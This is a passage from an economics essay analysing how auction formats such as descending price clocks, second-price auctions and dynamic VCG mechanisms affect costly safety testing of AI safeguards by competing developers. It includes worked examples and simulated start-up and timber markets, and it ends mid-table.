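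All testing therefore happens while the price is too low to reveal much. Each test adds 0.01 on average, and testing stops being worthwhile once somebody stays in, which happens after about two tests, so the developers gain at most about 0.02 out of a possible 0.5. A test that costs almost its entire expected value is an extreme case, but the final price is uncertain in all rising auctions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also examine a bargaining procedure that Bulow and Klemperer, and later Roberts and Sweeting, had studied. The seller approaches buyers one at a time. The first can claim a provisional right to the item by bidding at least a minimum price. Each later buyer may challenge the current holder in a bidding contest, and the loser leaves for good.

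This can fail when the seller cannot tell what kind of developer it is approaching. Suppose nine developers in ten are safe and the rest are risky. A safe developer's test costs 59 and shows that the licence is worth 60. A risky developer's test costs 0.5 and has a 1 in 100 chance of showing that the licence is worth 100. The strike prices are 1 for a safe developer and 50 for a risky one, so all the risky developers should test first. With 3,000 developers, that plan would gain about 48.

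The seller will probably approach a safe developer first. That developer spends 59 on its test and, since it cannot get the money back, will bid up to 60 to keep the licence. A risky challenger would have a 0.01 probability of gaining at most 100 − 60 = 40. Its expected gain of at most 0.4 is less than the 0.5 its test costs, so nobody challenges and the total gain is about 1. In examples of this kind, simultaneous and rising-price auctions do much better, because only risky developers test, and they find the high value about half the time. Neither format is therefore always better.

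A fixed price, offered to one developer at a time, would remove uncertainty about the licence's price. In the one-in-a-hundred example, a price of 5 would give each developer an expected profit of 0.01 × 95 − 0.9 = 0.05 from testing. The developers would therefore test in turn until one succeeded, so they and the seller together would gain the full 10.

However, the seller has to know what price to set. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the developers' values are independent and the seller knows how likely each value is, charging the median of the highest covered call value secures half of the first best. With a fixed price, the licence may still go to an early developer when a later one would have valued it more. A descending clock also caps the price, and the seller does not need to work out the right price in advance.

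### Letting a central body order the tests

A central organiser could follow Weitzman's rule directly if it knew every developer's strike price and could see the results. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a procedure that Crémer, Spiegel and Zheng designed for those conditions. The organiser tells developers to test in turn and then holds an auction with a minimum price equal to the highest remaining strike price. Several AI developers gave METR confidential access, but an organiser would also need to know their testing costs and be able to enforce its instructions.

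If the organiser has to ask developers for this information, they may lie. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism deals with this by charging each participant for the loss that its presence causes the others. Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms*, give the example of two hockey tickets and three fans, who value a ticket at $1,000, $900 and $400. The first two fans get the tickets. If either had stayed away, the third would have got a ticket they valued at $400, so each winner pays $400. Winners gain nothing by misstating their own values, because their payments depend only on the others' bids.

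A dynamic version accounts for future events. Suppose the third fan will arrive a day later, with a value between $300 and $600, all equally likely. An early winner then pays $450, the loss they are expected to cause. Honesty is the best strategy only if the organiser has the probabilities right and later participants are also honest. Parkes and colleagues point out that if the third fan always bids $300, an early fan can pay less by pretending to arrive on the second day.

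For safety tests, the dynamic mechanism would work as follows.

1. Each developer reports its testing cost and the probability of every value it might find.
2. The central body calculates the strike prices and tells developers when to test.
3. Each developer that tests reports what it found.
4. Each developer pays the expected loss that its participation has caused the others, given what the central body knows at that point.

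If B finds 240 and takes the licence, A loses an expected gain of 77.5 − 15 = 62.5, so B pays 62.5. B pays nothing if it finds nothing. A never pays, because it gets its turn only when the licence is worthless to B. When both are honest, they reach the first best of 78.

Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that anyone would use such a mechanism. People find it hard to state a full probability distribution reliably. A developer that has never used a safeguard may have little basis for saying how likely each possible value is.

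Kleinberg and colleagues also object that many of the reports affect only what rivals pay. A could claim that its lower value is 69 when it is really 55. Its strike price would still be 70, so the order of testing would not change and A would still pay nothing, but B's payment after a success would rise from 62.5 to 69.5. If the two were colluding, A could claim a lower value of zero and cut B's payment to 35. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to push up each other's payments. They add that mechanisms of this type have many equilibria, nearly all of them inefficient.

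Asking for less information does not remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues sketch a version in which each developer reports only its strike price and one value drawn at random from its distribution. The random value affects only other developers' payments, so a developer with even a slight wish to help or harm a rival would report an extreme value.

Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Efficient Metadeliberation Auctions*, are more optimistic. They adapt the dynamic VCG mechanism to participants who must do costly research to learn what an item is worth to them. They use Gittins indices, a broader family of scores that includes the strike price, to decide who should research next. Honest participation is an equilibrium whatever private information the participants hold, even if they can also research what the item is worth to others. This extension matters because a developer might well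 investigate how useful a safeguard would be to a competitor. The mechanism does not stop developers from colluding or from reporting falsely to harm a rival.

### Ordering checks by what developers believe

A central body might instead run the checks itself and ask developers only what they expect it to find. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026) designs such a mechanism for financial transactions. Users leave standing instructions, such as an order to sell if a price falls below some level. A computer system checks the conditions one at a time and carries out the first instruction whose condition holds. Checks cost no money, but each one delays the transaction, which reduces its value.

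In the simpler of their two mechanisms, everyone knows what each transaction is worth. Participants report how likely each condition is to hold, and the mechanism uses the highest report for each. If that report is q, the transaction is worth v and each check reduces the value of a later transaction by a factor δ, the condition receives the score

qv/(1 − δ + δq).

The system checks the highest score first. Whoever made the highest report pays the transaction's expected value in advance, calculated as if all the adopted reports were correct.

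In their example, δ is 0.9. Transaction A is worth 10 and has a highest report of 0.5, while transaction B is worth 6 and has a highest report of 0.8. The scores are 9.09 and 5.85, so the system checks A first even though B is more likely to succeed. The participant behind A pays 5. The system checks B one step later, and only if A fails, so the participant behind B pays 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.16. Neither participant gets a refund, even if the system never checks B. A participant can get its condition checked sooner by exaggerating, but it pays more.

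This is closer than the licence example to a flaw that several developers share. Ash and Birch could disagree about how likely the flaw is, and each would report a single probability instead of a whole distribution. An organiser with one testing team could use the reports to decide which suspected flaw to examine first. Sompolinsky and colleagues do not discuss safety testing, and their model leaves out two of its main difficulties, private testing costs and secret results, because the system does the checking instead of the developers.

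The guarantee from Sompolinsky and colleagues concerns the organiser's revenue, not welfare. They argue that when participants disagree about the odds, adding up the gains each expects would count bets as if they created value. In their example, two participants with opposite beliefs each pay the organiser a large sum because each expects to win it back from the other. The organiser can collect any amount this way without allocating anything of value, so the paper's benchmark excludes revenue that rests only on such bets.

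Against that benchmark, the simpler mechanism earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue, but only in certain equilibria and only if every condition has enough participants with similarly high beliefs. Without a close rival, the most confident participant can report a much lower probability and pay very little. The guaranteed fraction is proportional to (1 − δ)², which is 0.01 when δ is 0.9. Sompolinsky and colleagues leave open whether a suitable equilibrium always exists.

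Their search ends at the first success, because the system can carry out only one transaction at a time. An organiser looking for flaws would normally continue after finding one, since the next might be just as dangerous. The order of the tests would then affect how soon developers learned of each flaw, but would not save the cost of the remaining tests.

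## Bidding for a start-up or a timber tract

A descending clock needs no central body to order the tests, and it caps the price before a developer tests. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, because of this cap, any welfare guarantee for a clock whose bidders already know their values also holds when bidders must pay to learn them, provided that each bidder's covered call value replaces its actual value. They then estimate how much the clock would gain in takeovers of start-up companies and auctions of American timber.

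### Bidders that already know their values

Without inspection costs, a descending clock is equivalent to a first-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In a clock auction, each bidder only chooses the price at which it will claim the object, and it learns nothing useful about its rivals until the sale is over.

An example from the economist William Vickrey, which Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, retell, shows how bidders choose that price. Two bidders each know what the object is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 million. Suppose one of them always claims when the price has fallen to half its value. The other, with a value of v million, then wins with probability 2b if it plans to claim at a price of b million, so its expected profit is

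(v − b) × 2b.

This is largest at b = v/2. A bidder's best reply to a rival that claims at half its value is therefore to do the same, so the two strategies form an equilibrium in which the bidder with the higher value always wins.

### The same sale with a test to pay for

For every bidder that must pay to inspect, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a counterpart that knows its own value without paying. That value is the bidder's covered call value, the smaller of its actual value v and its strike price σ. Their main theorem matches the equilibria of the sale to the original bidders one to one with those of the sale to their counterparts, apart from differences that affect nobody. In each matched pair, the bidders expect the same profits and the seller expects the same revenue.

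The proof shows how a bidder can copy its counterpart. In an invented example, two developers want an exclusive licence to a safeguard. Each has a strike price, σ, between 0 and $1 million, which only that developer knows. The likelihood of a strike price is proportional to its size. A test costs σ/4 and reveals the licence's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2σ. The value exceeds σ half the time, by σ/2 on average, so the expected gain from being able to buy at σ is σ/4. This equals the cost of the test, as the definition of a strike price requires.

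With these figures, each developer's covered call value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 million. The counterparts are therefore in the same position as Vickrey's two bidders, who each claim when the price reaches half their value. A developer with a strike price of $800,000 and a test that costs $200,000 copies its counterpart as follows.

1. It waits until the price reaches $400,000, where a counterpart with a value of $800,000 would claim, and then it tests.
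2. If the licence turns out to be worth $800,000 or more, it claims immediately and pays $400,000.
3. If the licence is worth less, say $500,000, it waits until the price reaches $250,000, where a counterpart with that value would claim.

In both cases it pays half its covered call value, just as its counterpart would. The price at the time of the test cannot be above the strike price, because no sensible bidder with a known value of $800,000 would pay more than that. The developer can therefore always take the licence when it finds a value above its strike price, and its covered call value then fully accounts for the cost of the test.

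To show that the developer has no better plan, Kleinberg and colleagues have the counterpart copy the developer. If the counterpart's value is below σ, the counterpart acts as the developer would after finding that value. If its value is exactly σ, it picks a pretend value above σ at random, with the odds the developer would face, and acts on that. It then wins in the same cases and at the same prices as the developer would.

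The inequality in the last section implies that, on average, a developer's winnings minus its test costs are at most the covered call value it wins. So no plan can earn the developer more than its counterpart would earn by following the same plan. The developer earns strictly less than its counterpart if it sometimes tests, finds a value above σ and then fails to claim the licence.

Rivals see neither a developer's tests nor the results, so they cannot tell the developer from its counterpart without inspection costs. Kleinberg and colleagues can therefore replace each bidder with its counterpart, one at a time, without changing anyone else's best reply, until no bidder has inspection costs.

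In the licence example, the two developers and the owner together gain about $667,000 on average, which is the first best. Each developer tests two times in three. If both tested at the start and the one with the higher value took the licence, the average gain would be $600,000. The licence would be worth slightly more to the winner on average, $933,000 instead of $917,000, but the tests would cost $333,000 instead of $250,000.

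A sealed first-price auction does not have this advantage when inspection is costly, because each developer would have to decide whether to test before it knew whether a rival had offered more. Kleinberg and colleagues credit Paavo Miettinen with first observing this difference between the two formats, in an earlier paper.

### Where the 63 per cent comes from

The theorem reduces the welfare question to one about bidders with known values. The guarantee limits how much welfare is lost when a bidder waits too long and loses to another bidder that values the object less.

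Let κ be the highest covered call value in a particular sale, and let p be the price at which another bidder would claim if the bidder with that value did not take part. Suppose this bidder considers claiming at κ/2.

- If p is above κ/2, a rival claims first, and the seller receives more than κ/2.
- If p is below κ/2, the bidder wins and makes a profit of κ/2.

Either way, the seller's revenue and the bidder's profit from this plan add up to at least κ/2. In equilibrium the bidder must expect at least as much profit as the plan would bring, and welfare is the seller's revenue plus all bidders' profits. Expected welfare is therefore at least half of the first best, which is the expected highest covered call value. The bidder doesn't need to know its value is the highest, because every bidder could adopt the same plan without expecting a loss.

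A random discount improves the bound. Let the bidder draw a number r between 1/e and 1 with density 1/r, so that smaller discounts are more likely, and plan to claim at (1 − r)κ. It wins if that price is above p, which means that r is below 1 − p/κ, and its profit is then rκ. If p is no more than (1 − 1/e)κ, its expected profit is

∫ rκ × (1/r) dr, from 1/e to 1 − p/κ, = (1 − 1/e)κ − p.

The seller receives at least p in equilibrium, so the two amounts add up to at least (1 − 1/e)κ, or about 63 per cent of κ. If p is higher than that, the seller's revenue alone exceeds that amount. For example, if κ = 100 and p = 40, the plan has an expected profit of 23.2, and 23.2 + 40 = 63.2.

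This is the standard argument for first-price auctions without inspection costs, for which *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) proves the same bound. A developer that must pay for a test can also follow the plan. It tests when the price reaches (1 − r)σ, claims immediately if the value is at least σ, and otherwise waits until the price reaches (1 − r)v. Whenever it wins, it pays exactly (1 − r) times its covered call value, so the same calculation applies.

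The guarantee weakens slowly if bidders make mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when every bidder earns at least a share α of the most it could have earned, welfare is at least 1 − e^(−α) of the first best. If bidders earn only 70 per cent of their best possible profit, welfare is still at least half of the first best.

If an organiser sells several different objects on one clock and each bidder wants only one, the guarantee falls to about 43 per cent. The loss from strategic bidding is smaller than this suggests, because the best practical method Kleinberg and colleagues know of guarantees only 50 per cent even when the organiser has all the bidders' initial information. *High Welfare Matching Markets via Descending Price* (2022) extends strike prices to markets where participants choose one another as partners. It also assumes that inspection takes no time.

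### Identical, unequal and correlated bidders

The clock achieves the full first best if all bidders have the same distribution of covered call values, their private information is independent and they all follow the same strategy. Bidders with higher covered call values then always claim earlier, so the bidder with the highest covered call value wins.

The bidders need not have equal costs for this to hold. Developer B in the last section had a test that cost 20 and a strike price of 140. A developer whose test costs 5 and has the same 0.2 chance of success, but reveals a value of only 165 if it succeeds, also has a strike price of 140, so the two have the same distribution of covered call values. Gretschko and Simon (2024) also find, in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism with Covert Information Acquisition*, that a descending clock is nearly efficient when bidders are alike and information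 costs are moderate. In their model, bidders can learn about their values gradually and in secret.

The outcome can be inefficient if everyone knows that one bidder is stronger. In another of Jin and Lu's examples, Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice waits for a bargain because Bob's value is probably well below hers, but she varies the price at which she claims. When Bob's value is 0.75, he claims at about 0.67 and wins 55 per cent of the time. Across all his possible values, he wins one sale in four, although he never values the object more than Alice does. The welfare loss is only about 3.7 per cent, because Bob mostly wins when his value is close to hers.

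When Kleinberg and colleagues wrote their paper in 2016, nobody knew whether bidders with independent values could do as badly as 63 per cent of the highest possible welfare. Jin and Lu have since proved that in first-price auctions with independent values, every equilibrium reaches at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent, of that maximum, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier research had placed the guarantee between 74.3 and 86.9 per cent. In the worst case, one bidder with a fixed high value faces many weaker rivals, each with little chance of winning, but one of them wins fairly often.

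The equivalence theorem extends Jin and Lu's result to settings with inspection costs, which they do not discuss. If the developers' private information is independent, their covered call values are too, and the clock has the same equilibria as a first-price auction with those values. The guarantee for unequal, independent developers therefore rises from 63 to 86.5 per cent.

If developers' private information is correlated, the guarantee is still only 63 per cent, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite a proof that first-price auctions with arbitrary correlation can do that badly. Such correlation could easily arise. If a new kind of model were harder to test, for example, everyone's costs might rise together. Even the 63 per cent guarantee requires that, once everyone's initial information is fixed, one developer's test result is independent of another's value.

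### Takeovers of start-ups

These guarantees are for the worst equilibrium of the worst example, so they are a poor guide to how the clock would perform in a typical sale. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated equilibria for two markets.

The first case was the purchase of start-ups by established companies. A buyer must investigate a start-up's finances, contracts and technology before completing the deal, which costs 20 to 40 per cent of the price, according to press reports. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed five bidders and set the average inspection cost at about a third of the average value. The part of a bidder's value that everyone knew accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of value, the part that only the bidder knew for 40 per cent, and the part that it could learn only by inspecting for 50 per cent.

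They compared the clock with a sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The comparison is demanding because Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki had already proved that this auction is the most efficient format in which everyone acts simultaneously. Bidders could bid without inspecting, but a winner that had not inspected then had to pay for an inspection.

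In the standard case, the second-price auction lost 3 per cent of the first best and the clock lost 0.01 per cent. For a start-up with a possible gain of $100 million, those losses are $3 million and $10,000. The table shows the results for each market's standard case and for the most informative variations.

| Setting | Second-price auction | Sequential bargaining | Descending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
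| Start-up, standard case with 5 bidders | 3% | – | 0.01% |
| Start-up, 2 bidders | 1% | – | 1% |
| Start-up, 10 bidders | 5% | – | 0% |
| Start-up, inspection reveals 80% of the variation | 7% | – | 0.01% |
| Start-up, worst case with 20 bidders | 50% | – | 0% |
| Timber, standard case with 4 loggers and 4 mills | 2.5% | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| Timber, 4 loggers and 7 mills | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.79% |
| Timber, inspection costs about a third of value | 17% | 3.8% | 0.02% |

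With two bidders, the clock had no advantage. Both formats lost about 1 per cent, and which one did better varied between sets of simulated bidders. The start-up calibration therefore gives no welfare reason to prefer a clock when only two developers want a licence.

In the 20-bidder case, bidders could learn about 98 per cent of the variation in value only by inspecting, and an inspection cost more than half of the average value. The second-price auction lost half of the possible gain. The clock lost nothing, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem already implied that result because they had made the bidders identical in advance. The calculation shows how badly a second-price auction can do, but it does not test the clock with unequal bidders.

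The second-price auction did fairly well in ordinary cases because bidders knew a lot before they inspected. In the standard case, even a seller that gave the start-up to the bidder with the highest expected value after inspection costs, and had only that bidder inspect, would have lost just 7 per cent. In the second-price auction, only 52 to 59 per cent of winners had inspected before they bid, but the right bidder won more than 80 per cent of the time.

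The losses arose because the second-price auction sometimes led the wrong bidders to inspect, or gave the start-up to a bidder that would have lost if a rival had inspected first. They did not come from too many inspections, since in three simulated auctions 24 to 28 per cent of bidders inspected under the second-price rules, compared with 27 to 30 per cent with the price clock. (Kleinberg and colleagues say elsewhere that the second-price auction typically has about half as many inspections, which does not match these counts.)

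The welfare figures understate how much sellers stood to gain from the clock. The second-price auction raised only 50 to 70 per cent of the clock's revenue, depending on the case. Many of its bidders still expected to pay for an inspection if they won, so they bid less. On the clock, every winner had paid for its inspection before claiming. The owner of an AI safeguard might therefore prefer a clock even if its customers gained little from it.

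### Auctions of timber

The second calculation used estimates that James Roberts and Andrew Sweeting made from American timber auctions. Four logging companies and four mills bid for the right to cut timber from a tract. The typical mill values a tract about 46 per cent more than the typical logging company does, and an inspection costs only a few per cent of the tract's value.

Roberts and Sweeting compared a second-price auction with the sequential bargaining described in the last section, and Kleinberg and colleagues later added the price clock to the comparison. The losses were 2.5 per cent for the second-price auction, 0.79 per cent for sequential bargaining and 0.02 per cent for the clock.

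The second-price figure is probably too high for a fair comparison. Roberts and Sweeting required bidders to inspect before bidding, which makes their second-price auction less efficient than the one in the start-up calculation. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent benefit of sequential bargaining may come from this rule.

Higher inspection costs increased the clock's advantage. When an inspection cost about a third of the tract's value, the second-price auction lost 17 per cent and sequential bargaining lost 3.8 per cent, while the clock still lost 0.02 per cent. The clock lost the most, 0.79 per cent, with seven mills and four loggers. In the standard case, the second-price auction raised 98 per cent as much revenue as the clock, and sequential bargaining raised 99 per cent. With the higher inspection cost, those figures fell to 79 and 94 per cent.

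Neither calculation includes an ordinary auction with rising bids and more than two bidders, because Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute its equilibria. Such an auction might do better than the second-price auction. Compte and Jehiel (2018), in *On the virtues of the ascending price auction*, point out that a bidder in a rising auction can wait until only one rival is left before paying for information, and can then drop out at no further cost if its value turns out to be low. A bidder in a sealed auction has to bid without that option.

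### Computed bidders and real ones

Both sets of results are computed equilibria, not observations of companies using a descending clock to buy start-ups or timber. The simulated bidders made no systematic mistakes. The start-up figures are also rough. Each averages only three sets of bidders, so Kleinberg and colleagues report a single significant digit.

Real bidders face large inspection costs. Kagel, Pevnitskaya and Ye (2008) report that companies competing for a billion-dollar asset often spend millions of dollars on information in the second stage of a sale. A laboratory experiment could help to show whether people also wait for the right price before they inspect. A brief search found no experiment that combined a descending clock with inspection costs, though one may exist.

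An experiment would be useful because the strategy is demanding. A developer has to work out its strike price and then decide how far below it to wait, which depends on what its rivals are likely to do. A developer afraid of losing the licence may test at too high a price and pay for a test that better timing would have made unnecessary. If it waits too long, a rival with a lower covered call value may claim the licence.

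### A fixed price

A seller could spare developers this calculation by offering the licence to them in turn at a fixed price. Each developer would run its test if its strike price was at least the fixed price, and would then buy if the value it found was also at least that price. It would not need to know anything about its rivals.

However, the seller would need to know a lot, because the last section's guarantee of half the first best requires setting the price at the median of the highest covered call value. The guarantee relies on the prophet inequality, a result from probability theory with a proof of only a few lines. We write π for the price and κ for the highest covered call value.

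1. Somebody buys with probability one half, which contributes π/2 to expected welfare.
2. Each developer has at least an even chance of receiving an offer, because half the time nobody buys at all. Its own covered call value is independent of whether the earlier developers bought.
3. Any amount by which a developer's covered call value exceeds π therefore counts at least half the time. Together, these amounts contribute at least half of the expected excess of κ over π.

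The two contributions add up to at least half of the expected value of κ. The second step requires independence, so this guarantee, unlike the clock's 63 per cent guarantee, does not cover correlated developers.

In the example with two developers and uniform covered call values, the median price is about $707,000. It yields an expected gain of $427,000, or 64 per cent of the $667,000 that the clock achieves. The median gives a safe guarantee, but a price of $333,000 would do better here, yielding $593,000, or 89 per cent. If the seller were too optimistic and charged $900,000, the gain would fall to $181,000. No fixed price reaches the first best in this example.

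A seller that knows more about the individual developers can raise the guarantee above one half. Kleinberg and colleagues note that approaching the developers in random order, with a different price for each, can raise it to 1 − 1/e, the same as the clock's general guarantee. But the seller would have to justify charging competitors different prices for the same licence.

On a clock, the bidders have to form beliefs about one another. Fu and Lin (2020), in *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, calculate how much data would be enough to advise them. They imagine a market organiser, for instance in real estate, that collects samples of what bidders' values have been and recommends when to inspect and when to claim. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders and to the inverse square of the permitted error. For ten bidders and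 an error of 5 per cent of the highest possible value, that is

10 / 0.05² = 4,000,

before constants and some slowly growing factors. With enough samples, the recommended strategies come close to an equilibrium and still secure 63 per cent of the first best, minus a small error.

An organiser of safety tests is unlikely to have thousands of comparable cases to learn from, especially for a new kind of safeguard. It would have just as much trouble calculating a good fixed price. But with a clock, a wrong guess cannot make the licence too expensive for everyone, because the price keeps falling until somebody accepts it.

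## One finding worth the same to every developer

The guarantees in the last section apply when one developer's test result doesn't indicate what a licence is worth to another, but the result of a shared safety test often does. If anyone can get past a filter for dangerous requests with the same simple trick, the filter is worth little to any developer, and a company that tests it after a rival learns nothing new.

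Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a seller offering one item that is worth the same unknown amount v to every bidder. All bidders start with the same beliefs about v, and each can learn v by paying a testing cost that only it knows. As before, tests and results stay secret, and a bidder must test the item before claiming it, a rule that the next section drops. For AI developers, the item could again be an exclusive licence to a safeguard, so the model still leaves out findings that everyone can use at once.

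One test would settle the matter for everybody. The only question of efficiency is therefore whether the developer with the lowest cost tests, and tests alone. If that cost is c, the first best is

E[v⁺] − c,

where v⁺, as before, counts a negative value as zero. If every developer's cost is higher than E[v⁺], nobody should test.

Suppose the licence is equally likely to be worth $10 million or nothing. Ash can test the safeguard for $1 million and Birch for $2 million. If only Ash tests, the two together gain $4 million on average (0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4). They gain $3 million if only Birch tests, $2 million if both test and nothing if neither does.

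The strike price σ solves 0.5 × (10 − σ) = c, which gives 8 for Ash and 6 for Birch. Because every developer faces the same odds, a lower testing cost c means a higher strike price, so a falling price first reaches the strike price of the developer with the lowest cost. That developer may not act first, because it would like to wait for a lower price.

### A rising price can pick the wrong tester

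In an auction with rising bids, the bidder whose test costs the most may be the one who runs it. Kleinberg and colleagues show this with two bidders, again called Alice and Bob. The figures here are illustrative. The licence is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, Alice's test costs 0.1 and Bob's costs 4.9.

Suppose Bob tests as soon as the auction opens and, if he finds 10, stays in until the price reaches 10. Alice expects him to do this. If she tests as well, she can win a good licence only by paying 10 for it, so she has spent 0.1 for nothing. Watching Bob instead of testing does not help her either, because he will outbid her at every price worth paying. She therefore drops out at once, and Bob gets the licence for almost nothing whenever it is good. His expected gain is

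0.5 × 10 − 4.9 = 0.1,

which is just enough to make his test worthwhile. Neither can gain by changing only their own plan, so this is an equilibrium. Alice and Bob together gain 0.1, but they would have gained 4.9 if Alice had been the one to test. They have lost about 98 per cent of the first best, and the loss approaches 100 per cent as Bob's cost approaches 5.

The same auction has another equilibrium in which Alice tests and Bob drops out, and that one is efficient. Which of the two occurs depends on what Alice and Bob expect each other to do.

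A falling price avoids the bad outcome in this example. Bob loses money on average if he tests and claims at any price above 0.2, because 0.5 × (10 − 0.2) is exactly his cost of 4.9. Alice can therefore wait until the price is just above 0.2, test, and claim the licence if it is good. Her expected gain from this plan is

0.5 × (10 − 0.2) − 0.1 = 4.8.

In any equilibrium, Alice's expected payoff is at least 4.8. Bob can always refuse to take part, so he does not expect a loss, and the seller's revenue cannot be negative. Total welfare is therefore at least 4.8 out of a possible 4.9. Alice keeps nearly all of it, so the seller might prefer a different format.

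### The common-value guarantee

Kleinberg and colleagues state in Proposition 6 that every equilibrium of a common-value sale with a falling clock reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the first best, or about 63 per cent, the same share as with private values. The proof is in an appendix to the full paper because the version in the conference proceedings is only two pages long.

The proof resembles the one in the last section. Let i be the developer with the lowest cost, and let w be the first best, E[v⁺] minus that cost. We consider what i would earn if it switched from its equilibrium strategy to the following plan.

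1. It draws the same random discount r as in that proof.
2. It waits until the price is (1 − r)w and tests then, unless someone has already claimed the licence.
3. It claims the licence immediately, unless the licence turns out to be worth less than nothing.

Under this plan, i may pay more for the licence than it is worth, but it never pays more than (1 − r)w. Its expected profit once it gets the chance to test is therefore at least

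w − (1 − r)w = rw.

The rest follows the earlier proof, with w in place of the highest covered call value. If p is the price at which somebody else would claim without i in the sale, the seller's revenue is at least p and i's profit from the plan is at least (1 − 1/e)w − p. Welfare in equilibrium is therefore at least (1 − 1/e)w. In the example with Ash and Birch, w is 4, so welfare is at least about 2.53. If Birch would claim at a price of 1, the seller receives at least 1 and Ash's plan earns Ash at least about 1.53, which add up to the same bound.

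Even if the guarantee holds, up to 37 per cent of the first best may be lost because the wrong developer tests, two developers test or nobody does. In this example, the guarantee allows Birch to do all the testing, since that would still yield 3 out of 4. It also allows both developers to test in some sales, but not in all of them, since both testing every time would yield only 2.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

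- The licence is worth the same to every developer, and only one developer can have it.
- Everyone starts with the same odds for its value, and no developer's cost is a clue to that value. The costs may be related to one another.
- A test takes no time and reveals the value exactly.
- Nobody can claim the licence without testing it.
- Developers care only about their expected profit, and each chooses its best reply to the others.
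- When i gets its chance to test, the odds that the licence is good are the same as at the start.

The last assumption is implicit in the calculation of i's profit, and it conflicts with keeping results secret.

### What silence reveals

When a developer claims the licence, everyone can infer that it is worth more than the price, but by then the sale is over. While no one has claimed it, it is harder to tell whether rivals have tested and found nothing of value or are still waiting for a lower price.

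Suppose again that the licence is worth 10 or nothing with equal chance and that Birch's test costs 2. Ash's test now costs either 1 or 4, also with equal chance, and only Ash knows which. At the starting odds, Birch would break even by testing at a price of 6. If Ash's test costs 1, Ash runs it when the price is just above 6. Ash claims the licence if the test shows that the licence is worth 10, and otherwise says nothing.

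The price then falls past 6 and nobody has claimed. Birch considers the four cases that were equally likely at the start.

| Ash's cost | Value of licence | What Ash does just above 6 | Welfare | First best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Tests and claims | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | Tests and stays silent | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 | Waits | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | Waits | −2 | −2 |
| **Average** | | | **3** | **3.5** |

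Silence rules out the case in which Ash claims. The licence is good in only one of the other three, so Birch's probability of a good licence falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Its new break-even price t solves

(1/3) × (10 − t) = 2,

so t = 4. Birch tests when the price gets there, before an Ash with a cost of 4 would consider testing.

The whole loss comes when Ash has tested a worthless licence and Birch then pays 2 to learn what Ash already knows. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.5, and welfare is 3 instead of 3.5.

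If Ash announced its result, the loss would disappear. Birch would not test after a failure, and if it heard nothing, it would know Ash had not tested and the odds were still even. But Ash gains nothing by announcing a failure, and if the two companies compete, it may even prefer that Birch waste its money.

The example takes Ash's plan as given, but that plan is not part of an equilibrium. If Birch is going to wait until the price reaches 4, a low-cost Ash can raise its expected profit from 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 to 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 by testing just above 4 instead of just above 6. Birch would then have to reconsider what to infer from silence at a price of 5.

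### Why secret results break the guarantee

Ash and Birch still reached 86 per cent of the first best in that example, but the proof does not account for what happened to Birch. It calculates i's profit using the licence's initial probability of being good. But i is more likely to get a chance to test when the licence is worthless, because nobody claims a worthless licence however many developers have tested it. The proof also assumes that the seller receives the price p in every case, although a rival pays only if it finds that the licence is good.

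These problems affect the result as well as the proof. In the following example, which is not in the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, an equilibrium reaches only a third of the first best.

The licence is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Ash and Birch each have a testing cost of 4, and both know this. The first best is an expected surplus of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. Neither would test and claim at a price above 2, because at 2 the expected gain of 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4 just covers the testing cost.

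Each developer secretly chooses at random when it will test, if it tests at all. When the price has fallen to t, where t is between 2 and 0, the probability that a developer's chosen moment has not yet come is

4/(6 − t).

This probability falls from 1 at a price of 2 to 2/3 at a price of zero, so each developer has a two in three chance of never planning to test.

Suppose Birch follows this strategy and Ash considers testing at some price t. Half the time the licence is worthless, and Ash loses 4. The other half of the time the licence is good, and it is still available with probability 4/(6 − t), in which case Ash gains 10 − t − 4 = 6 − t. Its expected profit is

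0.5 × 4/(6 − t) × (6 − t) − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

Ash makes zero whichever price it picks between 2 and 0, and also makes zero if it never tests. Testing first and delaying the claim earns no more. Ash therefore can't do better than randomise in the same way, and neither can Birch, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

If the licence is good, at least one developer is willing to test with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The first to do so claims the licence immediately, for a gain of 6. If the licence is worthless, each developer tests a third of the time, and the average cost is 2 × (1/3) × 4 = 8/3. Expected welfare is therefore

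0.5 × (5/9) × 6 − 0.5 × 8/3 = 1/3.

That is 33 per cent of the first best, about half of what the proposition promises.

Most of the loss comes from skipped tests. In four cases out of nine, nobody tests, which accounts for 0.44 of the average loss. In one case out of 18, both developers test a worthless licence, which accounts for another 0.22. A lower price makes a test more attractive, but continued silence makes the licence less likely to be good, and the two effects cancel out. By the time the price reaches zero, Ash's estimate of the chance that the licence is good has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. Even a free licence is then worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, which equals the cost of the test.

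The loss is smaller when tests are cheap. For two developers with the same cost c, the same method works with c/(10 − c − t) in place of 4/(6 − t).

| Cost of each test | First best | Chance that nobody tests | Share of first best reached |
|---|---|---|---|
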